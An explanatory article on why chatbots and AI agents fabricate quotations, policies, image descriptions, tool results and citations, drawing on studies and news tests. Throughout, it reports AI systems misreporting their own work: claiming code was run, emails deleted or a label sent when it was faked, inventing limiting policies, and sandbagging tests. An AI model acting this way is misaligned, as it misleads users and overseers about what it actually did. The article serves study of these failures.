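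*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* provides more direct evidence that a model can invent reasons to fit an answer. The 2026 paper describes an experiment that altered the internal activity of small models to push them towards the opposite answer. In one question, a golfer called Mel finished above Ada, so Ada could not have come first. A version of Qwen got this right at first. After the push, it wrote that Mel finishing above Ada "means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada could have won. The new answer depended on that false step. In another case, a stronger push produced near-gibberish, so some of the errors may come from general disruption.

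Models may also express doubt about an early mistake without abandoning it. *TuringSpace* (2026) studied the errors that open-weight reasoning models made on interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to block bots. The models' reasoning questioned the mistaken belief at least once in 89.4 per cent of attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5 per cent. The models often hallucinated evidence for the belief, especially when they had also worked out a correct alternative. Because the analysis traces failures back to their cause, it probably leaves out many attempts in which a model noticed its mistake in time. The results still show that a model writing "wait, let me check" is weak evidence that it has checked anything.

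A user can sometimes break the chain by asking about one claim from the reply in a new conversation, as Zhang and colleagues did. This works best for claims the model can work out again, such as whether 13 divides 9,677. It helps much less with the 2009 translation study, because the model can't work out from the question whether a journal published it, so the reader has to look for the article.

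## How a model describes things it has not seen or done

Suppose the reader stops asking about the 2009 study and asks about something real. Ellery's translation has a preface called "Keeping the Sense", and the reader asks the chatbot what she argues in it. The preface was not in the model's training text, but the title suggests that she puts literal meaning first. Translators also tend to use their prefaces to defend such a choice, admit its drawbacks and thank earlier translators. The model can write a fluent summary from this alone, and much of it may be right.

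A model can describe something it has no access to, because a file name, a question about a picture or a customer's query can narrow down what the description would probably contain. Models invent non-existent references in a similar way, but the document or company being described may be real, so checking that it exists won't reveal that the description is invented.

### Real documents with invented contents

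A summary can be useful if it is roughly right, but a quotation has to match its source word for word. In the Louisiana case mentioned earlier, a personal injury suit, the lawyer filed a motion to exclude evidence and attributed the seven faulty quotations in it to previous court rulings. The Straits Times reports that on 18 May 2026 Judge Jerry Edwards Jr fined him US$1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal work.

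Lawyers cite a ruling to support a particular point, so the sentence before a quotation largely determines what the quotation should contain. A model trained on many rulings can invent a suitable quotation in a judge's style. Someone has to search the ruling for the words to find out that they aren't there.

Asking Claude to correct the quotations was unlikely to help. If it had no access to the rulings, it could only replace one plausible sentence with another. Edwards still granted part of the motion. Charlotin says lawyers sometimes win despite such errors because their argument is right.

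### Rules that no company made

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes two chatbots that invented company rules. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, which makes AI coding software, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. Co-founder Michael Truell confirmed that the company had no such rule.

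Many companies set a deadline for claims or limit the number of devices, so both answers sounded like ordinary policies. Cursor's bot is the better example of a model filling in a likely answer, because it isn't clear that Air Canada's chatbot used a language model, and a scripted program can also give out a wrong rule.

Two cases can't show how often this happens. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi, 2026) tested a similar behaviour with 1,024 questions that required a model to look something up in an organisation's internal systems. Every lookup returned an unusable result. In 14.1 per cent of replies, the model either stated a value that the result couldn't support or declined to answer and blamed a policy or limitation it had invented.

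### Pictures nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, without providing the images. On average, the models described visual details without sign of doubt more than 60 per cent of the time. When the prompt included extra instructions of a kind common in AI testing, most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

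The descriptions included car number plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. The replies contained diseases more often than normal findings, and frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a serious type of heart attack. Someone whose photo of a mole failed to upload could be told that they had cancer.

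Asadi and colleagues think the cause is probably training. Training rewards a model for correctly answering questions about images, so if the question alone makes one answer likely, the model can learn to ignore the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) identifies a related gap in ordinary training, which never shows the model how to respond to a blank image. Training designed to fill this gap eliminated invented answers to blank images, but the model still invented some answers when it received a real image of the right kind that was not the one the question was about. It also started to decline some questions about valid images.

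Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that a model sometimes answers directly from the question's wording and sometimes forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. If so, removing clues from the questions would help only when the answer comes from the wording. The team trained classifiers on the internal activity of two open models to detect replies that seemed to ignore the image. These worked best on radiology questions, whose wording gives little away. The team counted a reply as ignoring the image if the model gave nearly the same reply without it, but that could also happen when the image confirms what the model would have guessed. They leave tests of cause and effect to later work.

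### Actions never taken

The research laboratory Transluce reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had finished tasks it hadn't, and invented past experiences. Programmers often write "I ran this and it worked", usually truthfully, and a model that imitates a helpful programmer can write the same sentence without running anything.

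The software around a model can contribute to its describing results it has not seen. To use a tool, a model writes a request, and the surrounding program should pause the model, run the tool and add the result to the text. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a set-up in which the program did not pause. In 462 of 469 wrong answers that commercial models gave without a successful tool request, the model wrote both a request and a final answer in the same stretch of text. The program accepted the final answer and ended the task before the tool could run, so the answer gave the result the model expected. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 per cent of attempts in this set-up and in 93.5 per cent when it used its built-in format for tool requests.

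*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Amazon. Each task included a pressure or obstacle, such as an order from a supposed authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. A language model then compared what each tested model told the user with a record of what it had done. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its searches and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

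In another task, systems had to forward a label for returning a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One system told the user that it couldn't read the attachment. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second system got the higher score for completing the task, so training on that score would reward faking the label.

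Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine models tested, also served as the judge. It found misleading reports in 24.8 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts, 15.0 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 12.7 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 1.7 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's. These percentages exclude attempts on which the judge reached no firm verdict. About 15 per cent of Astra's attempts were excluded for this reason, so its true rate could be higher.

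### Which cases have improved

OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks with problems such as broken tools or missing information, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The table combines results from the GPT-5 system card and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. It shows the percentage of replies from each model's reasoning version that OpenAI counted as failures.

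| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the charts removed | 87 | 9 | 34 | 54 |
| The same, when the prompt demanded a strict format | Not reported | Not reported | 34 | 89 |
| Browsing tool that returned only errors | 61 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't overcome | 47 | 17 | 18 | 26 |
| Sample of real use | 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 1.6 |

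Invented answers after a browsing failure became much rarer and stayed rare. Invented answers about missing charts fell by more, but rose again in GPT-5.2. OpenAI attributes part of that rise to strict prompts such as "Only output an integer", which didn't allow the model to say that the chart was missing. Strict prompts can't explain the whole rise, since the rate also went from 34 to 54 per cent when the format was looser. In some of its failures on the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 tried to build a missing program from scratch, which is less serious than claiming to have fixed it.

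The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is less reliable because the two reports describe the chart test differently. The GPT-5 report counts replies that a grader classed as deceptive, while the GPT-5.1 report counts attempts to answer. GPT-5's tests also resembled its training, so its low rates may not carry over to other situations. Asadi and colleagues found high rates of invented description in every leading model they tested, including GPT-5.

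The figures for real use come from a program that reads the model's reasoning and flags several kinds of misleading reply, including invented citations and overconfidence. In a check on OpenAI's own data, 81 per cent of its flags were correct. Newer models can still overlook missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in health conversations GPT-5.4 asked for missing context much less than GPT-5.2 did.

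The low rates for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that some recent models report their own actions far more accurately. No comparable series of measurements exists for invented quotations or company policies, so it is hard to say how much models have improved in those areas.

### Explaining an answer

When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the model can write a plausible explanation even if it has no reliable access to the process that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model's activity estimated the size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school textbook method of carrying the one.

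Asadi and colleagues ran an experiment in which the explanations could not have been accurate. They trained a small, text-only version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on a public set of more than 570,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions it outperformed the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote explanations of what the X-rays showed, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Since the model had never received an image, its answers must have come from patterns in the questions.

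This means that a good description of an X-ray is poor evidence that an image-reading model used the image, though it doesn't prove that the model ignores the X-ray when it has one. Asadi and colleagues also report that four leading models kept an average of 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on six tests when the images were missing. Some models depended on the images more than this average suggests. For example, the paper's counts imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only about 47 per cent of its accuracy on a microscopy test.

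The reasoning that a model writes before answering can also be misleading. In April 2026, OpenAI added results on this to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. One test for *sandbagging* (performing worse than one can) placed a hint in the prompt and checked whether it changed the answers. In some cases GPT-5.2 clearly stated in its reasoning that it should not use the hint, yet the hint still made it more likely to choose a wrong answer. In a different test, the reasoning often appeared to use a hint that had no clear effect on the answer. OpenAI doesn't say how often either happened in ordinary use. The reasoning is still useful evidence, because OpenAI also found that programs that read it detect misbehaviour much better than programs that see only actions.

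### Lying or failing to notice

OpenAI and Zhang's team both call these failures "deception", but neither measure requires proof that the model intended to mislead. Anthropic's honesty research uses a narrower test, which covers statements that a model believes to be false. Whether a model is deceptive depends on whether it registered that something was missing and then wrote as if it weren't. Missing access alone can't settle this, because an honest system can also lack a file or an image.

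| What researchers could do | If the model failed to notice | If the model is misleading the user |
|---|---|---|
| State clearly that the file is missing | Invented descriptions mostly stop | They continue |
| Read the model's reasoning | It treats the file as present | It mentions that the file is missing |
| Lower the model's score for admitting failure | Little changes at first | Invented descriptions become more common |

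Sethi and colleagues provide good evidence that models often fail to detect that information is missing or unusable. When a lookup returned an explicit error, none of the replies were dishonest by their definition. When it returned "ok" with a value that was blank, corrupted, out of date or otherwise unusable, the rate of dishonest replies reached 45.3 per cent. GPT-5.1's behaviour without images also fits this explanation. When Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests. If it had already detected that the image was missing and was answering as if it had seen one, the warning should have made little difference.

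A clear error message isn't always enough. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. The models still claimed an unsupported success in 22.8 per cent of replies. In the three models tested first, the rate was 85 per cent when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure. It was close to zero when the user made a neutral request or said that the matter was urgent. Much of this looks like obedience to a bad instruction, as when GPT-5.2 gave a number when the prompt allowed only a number. But the tasks also differed between conditions, so the wording may not be the only cause.

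Across all six models, a general instruction to be transparent reduced false claims of success to 9.3 per cent. A format that required the model to list the status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced them to 0.8 per cent. The test included no tasks in which the tool worked, so it can't show whether this format would also make models report failures that hadn't happened.

Some misleading reports are harder to explain as a failure to notice. In AgentDecept, the judge assigned a type to 414 misleading reports. Of these, 343 were explicit false claims, which can result from a failure to notice. Another 69, about one in six, left out an important fact that the system had already received, though the model may not have used it. But the system that made its own return label had run into the unreadable attachment and then gave its replacement the original filename.

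Internal signals might settle such cases. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise misleading reports, and the one for explicit false claims detected 56.8 per cent of them at a setting meant to wrongly flag 2 per cent of neutral turns. But they took these signals from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of the original attempts. Researchers would need to examine the internal activity of the system that faked the label, as it wrote the report, to learn whether it had registered the problem.

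## Why web search and links only partly solve the problem

Many of the errors described so far happen because the model has to write about something it has no text for, and web search can supply that text. A chatbot that finds and reads reviews of Ellery's translation is less likely to invent a study, and it can link to the reviews. But the reply still depends on which pages the search finds and how the model uses them.

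### From question to link

If the reader asks again which translation is the most faithful, this time with search switched on, the model first turns the question into a search query. If it searches for "Ellery most faithful translation", it will mostly find pages that praise her. A vague query can also lead it to the wrong articles. ChatEurope (2026), a group of media organisations that runs a chatbot for EU news, reviewed its first 16 months and nearly 89,700 messages. It found that the chatbot answers best when the question names a topic, a place and a period. With more general questions, the chatbot is more likely to use articles from a period the user didn't have in mind.

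The system then picks a few pages from the results. The blurb on the website of Ellery's publisher may well come first, because it contains all the words in the query. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports a more serious selection failure, discovered by the press freedom group RSF. ChatEurope avoids this risk by searching only a curated collection of news articles, but it can't answer questions those articles don't cover.

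The model then has to read the pages, and it can leave out details that change their meaning. ChatEurope started with the fastest model available but replaced it with a slower one because the first one's answers left out details from the articles. In a test by European broadcasters, ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11 per cent. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86 per cent.

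The model can mix what it has read on the web with what it learned in training. In May 2025, Microsoft's Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply. The model may also leave out hedges that were on the page, as it does in summaries.

Finally, the system attaches links. If the software copies each address from the search results, the page existed when the search engine found it. If the model writes the address itself, it can make one up, just as it can make up a DOI. This is probably why search makes non-existent sources rarer without eliminating them. A link to a real page can also be irrelevant to the answer. Under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, the search chatbot Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included an article about first-class train seats and one about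 a mumps outbreak in 2012.

### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is *correct* if the page supports the sentence, and *faithful* if the model relied on the page to write it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues drew this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They call it *post-rationalisation* when a model answers from what it learned in training and then cites a document that happens to agree. In their experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful.

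For a simple fact this may not matter much. If the reader wants to know when Ellery's book came out and the linked library page gives the year, the answer is well supported however the model reached it. It matters more for contested claims. Suppose training has made the model favour Ellery's version, and the search finds three reviews that prefer hers and three that prefer her rival's. The model can still favour Ellery's and link to a review that agrees. The citation is correct, but the reader will wrongly assume that the verdict was based on the review. The model would have given the same verdict without the search, and it picked the review to match.

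A citation can also be faithful but incorrect. ChatGPT probably took its figures on extreme weather from the page it cited, but it misreported them.

Readers can open a cited page to check whether it supports the claim, but they can't tell from the reply whether the model used that page to produce its answer. A researcher can test this by removing or altering the page and seeing whether the answer changes. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the page, because another page may have said the same thing.

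### News questions and borrowed opinions

BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the results of the broadcasters' test, one of the largest of its kind. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised it. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of four chatbots, in 14 languages. They asked each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block chatbots from their websites lifted the block. Journalists rated 2,709 replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called a problem "significant" if it would materially affect the reply, for example by misleading the reader.

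The table shows the percentage of replies with each kind of problem. The last row comes from the counts in the report's appendix.

| Problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant problem | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 | 45 |
| Significant problem with sources | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 | 31 |
| Opinion and fact confused, significant | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Opinion and fact confused, less serious | 19 | 15 | 18 | 18 | 17 |

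Google's Gemini accounts for more than half of the significant problems with sources. Without it, the rate falls from 31 to about 18 per cent. The category also includes replies with no links to specific pages, so the 31 per cent does not measure how often a real link fails to support its sentence. Such replies made up 42 per cent of Gemini's total. Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" without linking to the broadcaster it named. BBC/EBU suggest that the request to use the broadcaster's reporting may have prompted this.

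Confusing opinion with fact is the failure closest to the verdict on Ellery. Asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", a claim it took from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. Copilot also presented the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs as undisputed, although several economists had disputed it. In an otherwise factual answer about why people hate Tesla, Perplexity used claims from a satirical column without saying that it was satire. A reader who followed the link in the NATO answer would find the claim on the page, but attributed to Vondra, so checking only that the claim appears there would not reveal that Copilot had presented his opinion as fact.

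The chatbots sometimes attributed opinions to the wrong source. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" thought Viktor Orbán had undermined Hungary's democratic institutions, but SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, had only reported other people's criticism. Misattributing an opinion this way may be worse than not attributing it at all, because it gives a politician's or campaigner's view the authority of a news organisation.

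The rate was 6 per cent, or just under a quarter with the less serious cases included. It is probably higher on contested questions, though BBC/EBU don't report that rate separately. Many of the questions, such as who the pope is or how many countries will host the World Cup, gave the chatbots little opportunity to confuse opinion with fact. When BBC/EBU left out problems with sources, 40 per cent of replies to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem of some kind, compared with 9 per cent for the World Cup question.

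The journalists may have applied different standards, since the share of replies in which they found a significant confusion of opinion and fact ranged from 1 to 17 per cent between broadcasters. They were also judging how chatbots treated their own employers' work, and some broadcasters are in dispute with AI companies; CBC/Radio-Canada, for example, is suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the chatbots' names doesn't remove the journalists' interest in the result, but the published examples are specific enough for others to check.

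The chatbots may already have been improving. In the BBC's own set of replies, the share that significantly confused opinion with fact fell from 12 per cent in December 2024 to 3 per cent in the 2025 test. But the second figure was only about seven of 237 replies, and the earlier test used paid versions of some of the chatbots. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures in July 2026, which suggests there was no newer round to cite. The 2025 replies came from models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results are better evidence of the types of error than of how often they occur now.

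The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes an earlier and simpler test. In February 2025, researchers at this Columbia University centre gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that, when pasted into Google, returned the original article in the first three results. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37 per cent, and xAI's Grok 3 had the highest, at 94 per cent. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its replies.

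These rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt and some of the publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites. A tool that couldn't reach an article could still have reported that. Search may even have made chatbots less likely to decline. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots failed to answer 31 per cent of its test questions in August 2024 and none a year later (cited in BBC/EBU). It connects the change to live web search. A search nearly always returns something, so the model has material for an answer even when none of it settles the question.

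### Medical answers and long reports

In *Nature Communications* in 2025, Wu, Wu and colleagues described SourceCheckup, which tests whether the sources cited in medical answers support the claims beside them. It splits each answer into statements and uses a language model to compare each statement with the pages cited for it. They applied it to seven models' answers to 800 questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers contained something that their sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

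The two GPT-4o figures differ because an answer counts as fully supported only if all its statements are supported. If each statement independently had a 95 per cent chance of being supported, an answer with ten statements would be fully supported 60 per cent of the time, and a report with 100 statements less than 1 per cent of the time. An unsupported statement can still be true, so the 30 per cent figure is not a rate of medical errors.

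The length of an answer matters most for *research agents*, systems that run many searches and then write a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of these agents and of ordinary search chatbots, found that citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across systems. The research agents were less overconfident than the search chatbots, but they still gave heavily one-sided answers to questions on which people disagree. More searching doesn't guarantee that a report covers both sides, and a one-sided report with 50 links may persuade readers more than a single paragraph without links would.

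### When the pages disagree

A search for the two translations may return pages that contradict each other, and the model then has to weigh them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored signs that people use to judge a page, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

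Relevance is a reasonable way to choose which pages to read, but a poor way to decide which are right. A publisher's page headed "Why Ellery's is the most faithful translation" matches the reader's question better than a scholar's essay on the poet's metre, and it is easy to write. The signs of reliability that people look for, such as references, can also mislead, because anyone can add them to a page, and can invent them.

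A page can also contradict what the model learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this with more than 1,200 questions by changing the answers in the text it supplied. Models often replaced a correct answer with the false one in the text, over 60 per cent of the time in the study's headline result. They did this less often when the false answer was implausible, and more often when their confidence in their own answer was low. Developers want models to accept some corrections from a page, such as news that there is a new pope. But on a niche subject the model has little knowledge with which to spot a page's errors, and there may be no other page to compare it with.

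Both studies date from 2024 and tested models that are now old, but the broadcasters' replies from 2025 suggest that the problem persisted at least until then. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained that the chatbots presented personal blogs and social media posts beside established news organisations without indicating that some were less reliable. ChatGPT, for example, based an explanation of why eastern Germans vote for the far-right AfD on a Reddit thread. Copilot cited an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but reported only one of them. When a claim is contested, using only the most convincing page hides the disagreement, even if that page is a sensible choice.

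### Checking references afterwards

Universities, journals and conferences now use software to check references after a chatbot has written them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such checkers on 2,526 references to computer science papers, some genuine and some with faults such as an invented DOI or another paper's authors. The checkers differed more in how many genuine references they wrongly flagged, which ranged from 4.3 to 70.2 per cent, than in how well they caught false ones.

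False alarms matter so much because most references are genuine. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of which are false. Kim and colleagues consider this 2 per cent share realistic for a conference.

| Checker | False references caught, out of 20 | Genuine references flagged, out of 980 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 4 | 42 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 10 | 49 | 16% |
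| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| Kim and colleagues' own tool, then Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the last row is probably too favourable, because they developed the tool alongside the test. But it shows that database searches need not produce hundreds of false alarms. GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks many genuine papers. A database is likely to lack a genuine article about a little-read poet in a small Portuguese journal, for example. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference automatically only when several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record, and having a person check the other doubtful cases.

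The same checkers are much more useful on a chatbot's own reference list, where false references are more common. About 20 per cent of the references were fabricated in the mental health reviews that GPT-4o wrote for Linardon and colleagues. If the checkers' detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 70 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags on those reviews would be right, and 59 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's. In PubMed Central, where Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27 per cent of references are fabricated, only about one in 40 of Gemini's flags would be right.

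A checker can also do well on artificial examples and badly on real ones. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested checkers on two sets of references. The first mixed genuine references with ones the researchers had altered, and the second contained genuine and faulty references from real manuscripts and scholarly records. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the first set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second. GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72 per cent of the false references in each set, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that their artificial examples are realistic. But its false alarm rate rose from 17 per cent on the first set to 47 per cent on the second, so the first set was a poor guide to how often it would wrongly flag genuine references.

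Shi and colleagues' own system did much better on the second set, catching 444 of the 467 false references and wrongly flagging 149 genuine ones. It searches the web first and checks scholarly databases if the results are inconclusive, so an incomplete record in one place is less likely to cause a false alarm. But if 2 per cent of references were false, only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

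People also disagree about what a checker should flag. If a reference names a real paper but gives the wrong conference, some would call it a hallucination and others an ordinary mistake. Kim and colleagues found that which definition is used changes which checker ranks first.

These checkers test whether the cited work exists and whether its title, authors and other details are right, but none of them reads the work to see whether it supports the sentence. If the Ellery reply cited the real 2009 article on the poet's metre, the reference would pass, even though the article never compares translations. An author who removes only the flagged references could therefore end up with a list of real papers that don't support the text. SourceCheckup's method comes closer to what a reader needs, but it depends on a language model's judgement and on access to the full text, which is often behind a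 paywall. It also can't show that the source is right, so the sentence "Ellery's is the most faithful translation" would pass if it cited the publisher's blurb.

Readers can open the links, but probably few do so regularly. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a 2026 survey in which 4 per cent of people said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. The 4 per cent is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news, so it understates how often chatbot users click. Checking a whole reply can also take several hours, according to journalists in the broadcasters' test.

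A chatbot could make links quicker to check by quoting the passage it relied on beside each one. Ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear on the page, which would have caught many of the faulty quotations that BBC/EBU found. Of the 1,053 replies with direct quotes, 12 per cent had significant errors in the quotes. The reader would still have to judge whether the passage supports the claim and whose opinion it is, but could often do so in a few seconds.
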